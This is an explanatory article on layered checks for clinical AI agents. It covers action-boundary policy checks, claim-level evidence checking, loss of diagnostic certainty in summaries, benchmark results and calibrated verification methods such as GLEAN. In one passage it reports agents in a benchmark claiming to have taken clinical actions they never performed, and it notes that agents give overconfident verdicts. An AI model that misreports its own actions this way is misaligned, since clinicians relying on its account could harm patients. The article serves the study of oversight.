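# Layered verification of clinical AI agents: evidence checks, policy checks and audit records

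## What a clinical agent does and where its work can be checked

A clinical agent is a language model that works through a health-care task in several steps by calling software tools, including tools that change a patient's record. It might look up a patient's kidney function, read last month's clinic note, work out a dose and file the prescription, whereas a chatbot would only return text. Because other people act on what the agent files, developers and hospitals add checks with three aims. Epistemic soundness means the available evidence supports the agent's statements. Policy compliance means its actions follow clinical and institutional rules. Audit traceability means someone can reconstruct a decision afterwards.

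Researchers often use "agent" more broadly. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a health-care system as an agent if it loops over its own intermediate results, calls outside tools, keeps a memory across steps or divides work among several roles. The 223 studies it covers include systems that interpret scans or talk with patients. The checks matter most for agents that can make a "write", an action that changes something outside the agent, such as an order, a record entry or a message to a clinician.

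### The agent loop

Most of a clinical agent's work passes through the electronic health record. Software commonly reaches that record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format for exchanging health records that the major commercial vendors support. FHIR divides a record into typed units called resources. A Condition holds a diagnosis, an Observation holds a laboratory result or vital sign, a MedicationRequest holds a prescription, and a ServiceRequest holds an order for a test or a referral. A DocumentReference points to a clinical note or another document. Programs read resources with a GET request and create them with a POST request. Ordinary code can compare the coded fields of two resources, but a letter or a scan needs a person or a model to interpret it.

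*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) describes the full loop. The Stanford group adapted 100 tasks from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and loaded the patients' de-identified records onto a FHIR server. The agent starts with an instruction stating its role, the patient's identifier, the date and the required output. At turn $t$ it uses the instruction and all earlier results to choose a call $a_t$ to one of 14 tools. A surrounding program executes the call and adds the result to the history. The state of the record then goes from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, which differs from $s_t$ only if the call was a write. The loop ends when the agent gives a final response or reaches the limit of 100 turns. The tasks take 27 tool calls on average.

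In this set-up, the agent sees only the parts of the record it has requested, much as a doctor sees only the tabs she has opened. A document it never opens cannot influence an order it places twenty calls later, and an order based on a reading error can look ordinary when the agent places it.

In a sample task on the project page of Liu and colleagues, a patient with adrenal insufficiency, whose body makes too little cortisol, writes to report fatigue and unstable blood pressure. To complete the task, the agent must find the current hydrocortisone doses, recent laboratory results and blood-pressure trends, judge whether the dose is adequate, propose a new one, create a cardiology referral and save a plan that covers what to do if the symptoms persist. In the run shown on the page, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints.

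### Why a wrong write differs from a wrong answer

A wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but a wrong order goes straight into the queue that pharmacists, nurses and other software work from, where it looks the same as a correct one. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, call the distinction between recommendation and execution critical, and observe that many medical agents need explicit human approval for high-impact actions. Some actions are also final. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, simulated the paperwork between hospitals and insurers, where an agent cannot edit or rerun a step after submitting it. Hospital staff can usually cancel a drug order, but cancelling it does not reverse a dose the patient has already received.

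An agent can reach the right diagnosis and still fail to enter the right actions in the record. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of 31 models on 333 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks but carried out the complete set of clinical actions in only 49.8%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 87.4% and 39.3%. Mechanical errors can account for part of such a gap. When Liu and colleagues examined the failed actions of two leading models, the most common fault was that the agent had written the right action in its note but never created the order. *Cura 1T* (2026), a developer's account of a medical model, reports a related failure. Before further training, the model often identified the right action but sent a resource with a missing field or a wrong code, which the server rejected. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), some agents claimed to have taken clinical actions for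 which they had made no tool call. Anyone who read only the agent's text would have missed these faults.

The orders an agent writes can also vary when the patient's data stay the same. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 short tasks in a simulated record, five times each with identical inputs. They used two small open models and two temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. With Llama-3.1-8B at the higher temperature, 43 of the 50 tasks produced an order in at least one run, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 of them the orders differed in a coded value, a dose or the substance to measure, and in 26 the agent placed an order on some runs but not others. The benchmark failed all five runs in 22 of the 43 tasks, so its score did not show the variation.

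These are compressed models that a hospital could run on its own hardware, and the study reports no rate for stronger ones. At the lower temperature, the other model, Qwen3-4B, diverged in only 3 of the 20 tasks where it placed orders. Still, the result is a reason to check each write when the agent makes it, since an agent that passes a test run on one patient may place different orders on the next run for the same patient.

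### How capable the agents are

The best models now rarely fail on short tasks. *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 as the early leader on MedAgentBench with 69.67%. *Cura 1T* now reports 94.0% for its own model and 93.7% for the strongest frontier model in its comparison, though these figures come from the model's developer.

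*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) tested six agents on 75 longer tasks using real patient data, each graded pass or fail. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57.3%, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 50.7%, and the weakest agent passed 32.0%. Results varied widely by type of task. GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 tasks that involved building a predictive model, but no agent passed more than 3 of 10 tasks on CT scans or 2 of 10 on MRI. Each agent had one attempt per task, which leaves a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 68% around the top score, so the order of the leaders is uncertain. The tasks are mostly analysis, so the results show whether an agent can find and interpret clinical data but give little evidence about the orders it would place.

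PhysicianBench is more relevant to agents that do place orders. In May 2026 its top model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt. Clinical reasoning accounted for about half of all failed checkpoints across the 12 models. In the two models examined closely, these reasoning failures most often occurred because the agent left out a required element, such as a dose or a monitoring plan. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) later tested whether a medical harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its tools, improves results. With it, GPT-5.5 rose from 38% to 45% on the same tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 from 17% to 22%. The gains are more informative than the scores themselves, because the scoring is not consistent with the earlier study. These scores are labelled "Pass@3", but GPT-5.5 had scored 57.4% on a measure of the same name in May.

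Dense rules make the work harder still. In the insurance and care-management simulator of Chen and colleagues, agents had a handbook of 1,290 documents to follow, and the best of 30 configurations resolved 28.0% of tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents as patient advocates in 47 scenarios built from real cases. A strict pass requires the right outcome, valid permissions, sufficient evidence and no prohibited action. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcome in 81.6% of runs and a strict pass in 52.5%. When given a verified route to follow, two models exceeded 90%, which suggests that the agents mostly failed at finding a legitimate path through the bureaucracy. The benchmark has no human baseline, and the paper describes it as a challenge set, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents would break rules in ordinary advocacy work.

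All of these results come from simulation or stored records. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) rightly states that a strong result in a simulated workflow supports claims only about the simulated episodes, and that claims about patient safety or clinicians' workload need prospective studies with human participants.

### The action boundary and the other places for a check

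The action boundary is the point between an agent proposing an action and the action being executed. It exists because the language model does not access the record directly. The model produces a structured request that names, for example, a patient, a drug and a dose, and a separate program carries it out. Before it does, software can hold the request, inspect its fields, and then allow it, refuse it or escalate it to a human.

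MedAgentBench stops every write at the action boundary, before it reaches the record server. Its environment confirms that a POST request is readable and reports success to the agent. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses this design to have language models judge proposed orders, as they would at a real action boundary. However, when Bellibatlu and colleagues sent some of the agents' requests to an actual server, they found a destination that the server rejects, although the agent had been told the request succeeded. Approval at the boundary therefore doesn't show whether an order took effect, and someone has to check the record afterwards.

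Writes are harder to identify when an agent operates a hospital's on-screen interface with mouse and keyboard, as the agents do in *MedUIGym* (2026). A write is a click on a particular button, and the software around the agent must distinguish that click from hundreds that only open a menu or turn a page.

Checks can also run before or after the boundary. An evidence check tests whether the available sources support a statement, and a policy check tests whether a proposed action follows a stated rule. The audit record stores what the agent read, proposed and did, along with the result of each check.

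| Where the check sits | What it can examine | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Which records the agent may open, and which sources its task requires | Policy compliance for access; epistemic soundness for coverage |
| On a draft statement | The statement beside the sources behind it | Epistemic soundness |
| At the action boundary | The patient, drug, dose and destination of a proposed write | Policy compliance, and the evidence for the write |
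| At human sign-off | The proposed action and whatever the clinician can see of its basis | Epistemic soundness and policy compliance, through human judgment |
| Afterwards, on the record | The audit record beside the actual state of the health record | Traceability |

A check that runs before the agent reads anything is too early to examine what the agent will order. A check at the boundary can examine the full order but may be unable to detect that the agent never opened a particular document. For traceability, the software has to build the audit record throughout the process, although reviewers use it at the end. If nobody logs which documents the agent opened, no later review can recover the list. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluation should cover the whole system, because an agentic system links models, data sources, tools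 and human interventions in one sequence of steps. Even when a model performs well alone, some of its writes can bypass the boundary.

### Three kinds of assurance

A hospital can conclude more from some passed checks than from others. The firmest conclusion comes from a deterministic rule, which ordinary code runs and which always gives the same result for the same input. For example, a rule might reject every prescription above a set daily dose. No prescription above that dose will take effect, provided that every prescription goes through the code, the dose field uses the expected unit and nobody can switch the rule off. This is a deterministic guarantee under stated assumptions. It covers only the dose limit, so the rule would still pass a prescription for the wrong drug at a modest dose.

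Many clinical questions cannot be reduced to such a rule. For these, a developer may use an LLM checker, a language model that judges another agent's proposed action. The checker makes mistakes, but the developer can measure how often it misses errors and raises false alarms on a set of test cases. Those rates apply to a hospital only to the extent that its cases resemble the test cases, and even then they are averages, which can hide large differences between cases. On PhysicianBench, for example, GPT-5.5 had an overall success rate of 46.3%. If it had that same chance on every task and each run were independent, it would complete about 10% of tasks in all three runs. It completed 28%, so its successes cluster on tasks that it handles consistently. The overall rate is not enough to tell whether the next patient's case is one of them.

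An audit record lets a reviewer establish later what happened. The PhysicianBench software logs every model response, tool call and returned result, so a reviewer can check whether an agent requested a particular laboratory value before it placed an order. The log does not prevent errors by itself, and its usefulness depends on whether it is complete and unaltered.

The kind of assurance a check provides depends on how the developer builds it, regardless of where it sits. A policy check at the action boundary may be a line of code or a language model with a rulebook. Many systems combine the two. In Chen and colleagues' scoring, for example, a run passes only if both fixed tests and a language-model judge accept it. The fixed tests keep their guarantee, but anything that only the judge examines is subject to the judge's error rate.

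### An invented case

In this invented case, a clinical agent is preparing treatment for a patient with pneumonia. It proposes a prescription for amoxicillin, an antibiotic in the penicillin family. The order is waiting at the action boundary and has not taken effect. The structured allergy list in the patient's record is empty, but the record also contains a scanned letter in which another hospital reports that the patient reacted to penicillin with anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal allergic reaction.

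## Checking whether a statement is supported by the patient's record

Suppose an agent writes that a patient's chest CT on 3 March showed no blood clot in the lungs, and cites the radiologist's report. Checking that sentence against the evidence means answering four questions, each harder than the last.

| Question | In the CT example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist, and does it belong to this patient and this examination? | Is there a report with this number, filed under this patient and this scan? | Code, by comparing identifiers |
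| Does the source support the claim, with the same certainty, negation and date? | Did the radiologist write "no clot", or that a clot "cannot be excluded"? | Code for coded values such as a laboratory result; a language model or a clinician for text |
| Is the source current, and did the agent leave out anything important? | Did the radiologist amend the report, or did a later scan find a clot? | Code can sort documents by date and list the unopened ones; a model or a clinician has to judge which of them matter |
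| Is the source itself right? | Did the radiologist miss a clot? | Only another source, such as a second reading, or a new examination |

### Real quotations that fall short

Code can answer the first question by checking whether the identifiers match. This check depends on the hospital's filing, so a scan stored under the wrong patient will still pass. Developers can make the check stricter by requiring the agent to quote the words it relies on, so that code can search for them in the cited document.

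*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models supported their claims with quotations when answering 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. Code first checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. A language model then judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim beside it. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

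Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotation lacked. In one answer, the claim included the week of pregnancy at which to start aspirin, while the quoted recommendation gave only the dose and the purpose. The models rarely invented such details. When a second model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read for support for the remaining claims, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A clinician reading the original answer would still have had to do that search. These rates are for guidelines and may differ for patient records, which are longer and less orderly.

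### Checking a text claim by claim

A sentence in a clinical summary often makes several assertions, so a checker usually breaks the text into parts before judging it. VeriFact, a system from Stanford, splits the text into claims, retrieves passages from the patient's record for each one, labels each claim and adds up the labels. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested VeriFact on the part of the discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. They checked both the physicians' original accounts and new ones written by a language model for 100 patients from MIMIC-III. This database contains de-identified hospital records, with notes mainly from intensive care.

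The first step aims to split the text into atomic claims, which each make a single assertion. The instructions in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) also require a date for every claim, so that a laboratory value stays tied to its date. Splitting can create errors. One summary in the VeriFact study listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had not found. The splitter turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, although a heart ultrasound cannot examine that area.

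A splitter can also lose information. In one example from the annotation guide to *FactEHR*, a dataset for testing this kind of checking, a radiologist notes that fluid around the left lung has increased since the previous scan, but the extracted fact is only that there is fluid. No later step will check whether the fluid increased. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, found that models vary widely at splitting text into facts, with Llama-3 producing fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. Checking whole sentences avoids this loss, but sentences are more often too vague or incomplete to call true or false. This was the case for 19.8% of sentences in the physicians' own accounts, compared with 0.4% of atomic claims.

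In the second step, VeriFact also splits the whole record into facts, then searches them by meaning and wording for those closest to each claim. The number of facts retrieved affected accuracy more than any other setting. Agreement with clinicians was still rising at 50 facts per claim, the most the team's hardware allowed. The judge may mark a true claim as unsupported if the search misses the note that supports it, or accept a false claim if the search misses the only note that contradicts it.

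A language model then compares the claim with the retrieved facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". "Not supported" covers contradictions and claims that are only partly right. In one example, a summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact correctly labelled the claim "not supported", but it often used that label where clinicians chose "not addressed". The clinicians themselves agreed on only 31% to 34% of the claims that at least one of them had marked "not supported". The distinction matters because a contradiction calls for a correction, whereas an unaddressed claim may be something the doctor has just learned from the patient.

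The last step turns the labels into percentages. The summary with the breathing-tube error scored 90% because the checker confirmed 27 of its 30 claims. The other two unconfirmed claims were a history of heart-muscle disease, which the checker could not confirm, and vomiting, which the record did not mention. The score gives all three the same weight, although a wrong account of why a patient needed a breathing tube is more likely to affect later care than a mention of vomiting. A hospital that accepted every summary above 90% would let such errors through.

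VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims in the model-written summaries. Twenty-five clinicians had spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of atomic claims. These figures don't establish Chung and colleagues' suggestion that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this task, because the team scored VeriFact against a consensus, in which individual errors tend to cancel out, but scored the clinicians against one another. Most claims in these summaries were also true, so a checker could score highly while missing many of the errors. The team has released the labelled statements as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), so others can test their own checkers on them.

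Other work also finds close agreement with clinicians, though on the coarser task of scoring whole record summaries. According to the review *Artificial Authority*, Croxford and colleagues had a small OpenAI reasoning model score summaries on nine qualities. Its scores correlated with clinicians' scores at 0.818, and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for physicians. An overall score does not identify which sentence is false, so it is of limited use for stopping a particular statement.

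On accounts written by physicians, VeriFact's agreement fell to about 79%, even after the team merged the two negative labels. The doctors had drawn on conversations and on notes from other wards that the database lacks. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) extracted 33,522 facts from physicians' discharge summaries for 200 admissions and found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8%. For summaries written by two language models, the figures were 65.4% and 63.5%. The 18.8% is probably somewhat low, because a fact counted as supported only if a single chunk of the notes fully supported it, which excludes conclusions a doctor drew from several notes. Even so, a check that blocked every unsupported statement would block most of what physicians write at discharge. It makes more sense to block statements that contradict the record and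 to ask the author for the source of statements the record doesn't address.

### Whether a possible diagnosis stays possible

A summary that shortens "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" names the right disease and cites the right report, but it may lead the next doctor to start treatment instead of ordering another scan.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested how often this happens. They collected 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, and used fixed word patterns to find 9,184 medical findings, each paired with the phrase that expresses its certainty. Each pair was at one of five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, or only something to check for. Three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then summarized the documents for another clinician or rewrote them for patients.

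With a plain instruction, the models kept between 33% and 55% of the findings. They preserved the level of certainty in only 34% to 46% of those they kept, and turned 38% to 45% into definite statements. They rarely made a finding less certain. When the researchers told the models to leave hedged statements hedged, the best result for preserving certainty rose to 62.5%, but about a quarter of findings still became definite. Rewriting for patients, who are the readers least able to notice errors, was worse than summarizing for clinicians in every comparison.

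The rates cover more than hedged diagnoses, because about a third of the pairs are firm negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia". Two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample of the extracted pairs to be correct, so extraction mistakes account for some of the apparent changes. The three models are also weaker than the best now available. Even so, the errors overstate certainty so consistently that a check should look for them specifically.

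Such a check is feasible because a model can recognize uncertainty better than it preserves it. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level for 78.4% of 500 pairs. It did worst on "possible", which it had to distinguish from "probable". Code can also flag hedging words that are in the source but missing from the draft. Both methods depend on the splitter keeping those words. If it shortens "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", the judge will compare the wrong claim. General quality scores are no substitute for these checks, because a standard measure of textual similarity stayed at around 82% in every condition, including those where the models turned the most uncertain findings into definite ones.

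### Finding what is out of date or missing

A claim can match its source exactly and still mislead because a later note has replaced that source. Code can sort documents by date but cannot determine whether an old one still applies. A potassium result from last month is a poor guide to the patient's level today, but a severe allergic reaction from ten years ago may still affect which drug is safe. VeriFact's judge made little use of dates. Its accuracy was about the same whether it received the retrieved facts with timestamps or ranked by relevance, and it could accept an old error that a newer note had corrected.

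Omissions are harder still to detect, because a claim-level check examines only the claims in the text. Of the 6,301 facts that Dua and colleagues found both in a physician's summary and in the earlier notes, one model left out 67% and the other 57%. Not every omission is an error, since two competent doctors would also include different facts. To tell which omissions matter, someone has to specify in advance what a summary should contain. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a check that uses a jury of language models to judge whether given facts are present in a summary. It also compares the jury's verdicts with physicians' verdicts.

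*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds such requirements into a test of whole investigations. Clinicians wrote 25 types of audit question, and the team applied each to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from a single academic medical center, for 750 cases in total. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find levels of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, from before and after the scan, and must not confuse the time of the scan with the time a doctor ordered it. For every question, the specification lists three to nine parts of the database the agent should consult and four to eleven findings its report should address.

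The agent answers "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous". In the kidney example, the answer is "lack of data" if the record has no creatinine result after the scan. It is "medically ambiguous" if the patient is on long-term dialysis, because the usual thresholds do not apply. The team tested 16 systems, each a model combined with the software that operates it, and ran each system once on every case. This table shows the results for six of them, in percent.

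| System | Correct verdict | Correct, with no prohibited shortcut | Cited identifiers found in retrieved records | Claims supported by the evidence cited | Required findings addressed | Definite answer where the reference was indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 76.3 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 98.5 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 32.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6 | 64.8 | 99.3 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 42.0 |
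| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2 | 67.5 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 76.8 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 60.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 53.1 | 99.4 | 93.0 | 73.2 | 46.0 |

The three evidence columns correspond roughly to the first three questions, and performance falls as the questions get harder. Code checked the identifiers, and every system scored at least 98.5%. A language model judged whether the cited evidence supported each claim, and the 16 systems scored between 86.9% and 97.1%. On required findings, scores ranged from 60.4% to 84.3%. Results for policy documents followed the same pattern. The systems cited only 41% to 70% of the documents that applied to the case, although 76% to 90% of the documents they cited were applicable.

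Well-supported claims did not ensure a correct verdict. The evidence cited by GPT-5.6 Sol supported 97.1% of its claims, yet more than a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. Across the 16 systems, those with better-supported claims were no more accurate. One reason is that a report can cite evidence accurately but omit the finding that decides the case. Correct verdicts could also rest on poor investigations. The clinicians had listed prohibited shortcuts, such as inferring a medical event from an administrative code alone. When verdicts that relied on a prohibited shortcut were no longer counted as correct, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points.

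All 16 systems gave definite answers too often. They gave one in 21% to 55% of the cases where the reference verdict was indeterminate, but called only 7% to 17% of the answerable cases indeterminate. In one case, a patient with liver failure had fluid in the abdomen that might have been infected, but nobody had sampled it, so the right verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen systems gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, and seven of them answered that there was no infection. Code could have caught that error by checking the record for a test result.

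Asking the same system again would not reliably expose such errors. The team ran five systems three times each on a smaller set of 148 cases, and each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases.

The reference verdicts come mostly from models. Three systems, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each case, and the majority decided. Clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed with 64 of 70 majority verdicts, and all six disagreements were in cases where the models had split. The clinicians worked from the evidence in the models' reports and did not search the records themselves, so they could have missed anything that all three models missed. GPT-5.5 also judged the claims and findings columns, but Chatrath and colleagues found no sign that it favored its own reports on claim support, where it ranked fourth of the five OpenAI systems. The small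 gaps between the leading systems mean little, but all of them tend to answer too readily.

### When the source is wrong

All of these methods assume the record is true. Records contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text copied from earlier notes, and a claim that repeats one of these will pass. Checks against guidelines have the same weakness, since an agent can quote an outdated recommendation word for word and still pass.

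Language models that write notes add another source of error. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had a model insert an unsupported diagnosis into a note, worded as a possibility, in records from a pool of 300 hospital admissions. A second model then summarized the record. The main summarizing model they tested repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often occurs with the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The model almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and standard quality scores did not reflect the change. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged that 14 of the inserted diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of those reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

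Those summaries were faithful to the record. An evidence check would find the diagnosis in the note, expressed with the same uncertainty, and mark the claim as supported. Finding the same diagnosis in a second note would not help if its author had copied it from the first. To learn whether the diagnosis is right, someone has to ask the patient, consult a source that does not depend on the note, or repeat the examination.

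The code in an evidence check can guarantee that a cited document exists, is filed under the right patient and contains the quoted words, provided that the identifiers are correct and every citation goes through the code. Developers can only estimate how often the check is wrong about whether the passage supports the claim or whether anything important is missing, by measuring its error rate on similar cases. A statement can pass all of these checks and still be false if the record itself is wrong.

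In the amoxicillin case, the statement "no allergies are listed" would pass a check against the structured allergy list, because the patient's list is empty. A check would reveal the reported anaphylaxis only if it also required the agent to read scanned letters. Finding out whether the report is right would require information from the other hospital, the patient or an allergy test.

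## Estimating how likely a diagnosis or verdict is to be right

An agent that diagnoses acute pancreatitis may report every laboratory value and scan correctly and still name the wrong disease. The diagnosis depends on how well the pain, blood tests and imaging fit together, and on whether another disease would explain them better. No line in the record is enough to determine this, so comparing the agent's sentences with their sources cannot show whether the diagnosis is right. In the CliniCARE-Bench audits, even systems with well-supported claims often reached the wrong verdict. A checker can at best estimate the probability that such a conclusion is right. A hospital can then accept the conclusions most likely to be right and send the rest to a clinician.

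### Calibration, AUROC and the Brier score

A checker is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the conclusions are right. For example, 90% of the conclusions it rates 90% likely to be right should be right. Formally, $P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) applies this condition to language models that answer clinical questions with information missing. Expected calibration error (ECE), a common measure of miscalibration, groups cases by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of cases that were right.

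To help reviewers choose which cases to review, a checker has to give right conclusions higher scores than wrong ones. Calibration does not ensure this. If an agent is right 80% of the time, a checker that gives every case a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated but does not help with that choice. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate right conclusions from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the ranking (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*), so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged.

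The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared distance between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right conclusion and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - z_i)^2$$

Suppose an agent makes three diagnoses, of which the first two are right and the third is wrong. One checker gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being right. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is $(0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.6^2)/3 = 0.137$. Another checker gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and scores $(0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2)/3 = 0.03$. Both rank the two right diagnoses above the wrong one, so both have an AUROC of 1, but the first checker gives the wrong one far too high a probability.

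*A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) warns that the range of the Brier score depends on how common the outcome is. A checker that always gives the overall success rate as its estimate scores 0.25 if half of the conclusions are wrong, but 0.0475 if 5% are. A score of 0.06 would therefore be excellent in the first setting but worse than this baseline in the second.

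An agent's stated confidence is the easiest probability to obtain, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent is right. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models that had to choose between acting and escalating. Their average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.10 to 0.54. One model's confidence ranked its failures no better than chance, and the others reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.77. A tuned rule that used confidence alone changed none of the models' actions.

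### GLEAN: rating each step against guidelines

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the probability that a diagnosis is right by comparing each step of the diagnostic run with published clinical guidelines. They presented their checker, GLEAN, at the machine-learning conference ICML in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*.

GLEAN begins by retrieving one or three guidelines on the disease that the agent has diagnosed. These serve as the criteria. For each step $t$, a language model reads the guideline, the history so far, the new observation and what the agent did next. It has to answer YES or NO to whether the step is appropriate and consistent with the guideline, and its instructions are to answer NO if the step is premature or skips a required check. The software then reads off the probability that the model assigned to each answer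 and computes a rating:

$$s_t = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

With three guidelines, each step has three ratings, and GLEAN keeps the lowest and the average as its two features. It converts each feature to log-odds, so that 0.5 becomes zero and lower ratings become negative, and adds up the steps:

$$S_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta^{\,T-t} \log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

The discount $\beta$ is 0.5, so the last step counts in full, the one before it counts half and the one before that a quarter. This gives less weight to early steps, when the agent knows little about the patient. For example, if three steps are rated 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their log-odds are 2.20, 0 and 1.39, and the total is $0.25 \times 2.20 + 0.5 \times 0 + 1.39 = 1.94$.

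This total is evidence but not yet a probability. To convert it, GLEAN uses logistic regression, fitted on 100 runs for which the team knew whether the diagnosis was right:

$$\hat{p} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(w S_T + b)\right], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If $w$ were 1 and $b$ were −0.5, the example run would have a probability of 0.81. The regression is Bayesian, so it averages over 2,000 plausible values of $w$ and $b$ instead of relying on one best estimate, which matters with only 100 examples. This simple curve is adequate only if the log-odds of a right diagnosis rise roughly linearly with $S_T$. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 5,000 partial runs and found a close fit ($R^2 = 0.943$). When the model rated the same steps without a guideline, its ratings did not separate right runs from wrong ones.

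GLEAN looks for more evidence when the probability is too close to 0.5, meaning that its entropy is above 0.5. With natural logarithms, this covers probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. GLEAN adds another guideline on the same disease and retrieves two on competing diseases. If a step fits a competing guideline well, GLEAN lowers the step's rating, because findings that suit several diseases only weakly support any one of them.

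The team tested GLEAN on MIMIC-IV records for three abdominal diseases: diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). MIMIC's terms of use restrict commercial models, so the team used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B, as both agent and judge. For each, the team selected 2,000 runs, half with the right diagnosis and half with the wrong one. This table shows AUROC followed by Brier score for the larger model.

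| Method | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives a score for the diagnosis | 0.82 / 0.19 | 0.75 / 0.20 | 0.77 / 0.21 |
| Agreement among 16 runs on the same case | 0.91 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.82 / 0.21 |
| Model judges the whole run once, with a guideline | 0.86 / 0.19 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.18 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.98 / 0.06 | 0.96 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.14 |
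| GLEAN, with further evidence for uncertain cases | 0.99 / 0.05 | 0.96 / 0.08 | 0.91 / 0.12 |

GLEAN also did better than the other baselines, which included semantic entropy (a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning), asking the model to re-check its answer against the observations, and two trained reward models. The conference abstract, *GLEAN*, reports a 12% gain in AUROC over the best baseline and a 50% reduction in Brier score. Repeated runs did worst where the agent kept making the same mistake, because 16 identical wrong diagnoses are scored as high confidence. They also needed 78 model calls per case, compared with 14 for GLEAN with three guidelines.

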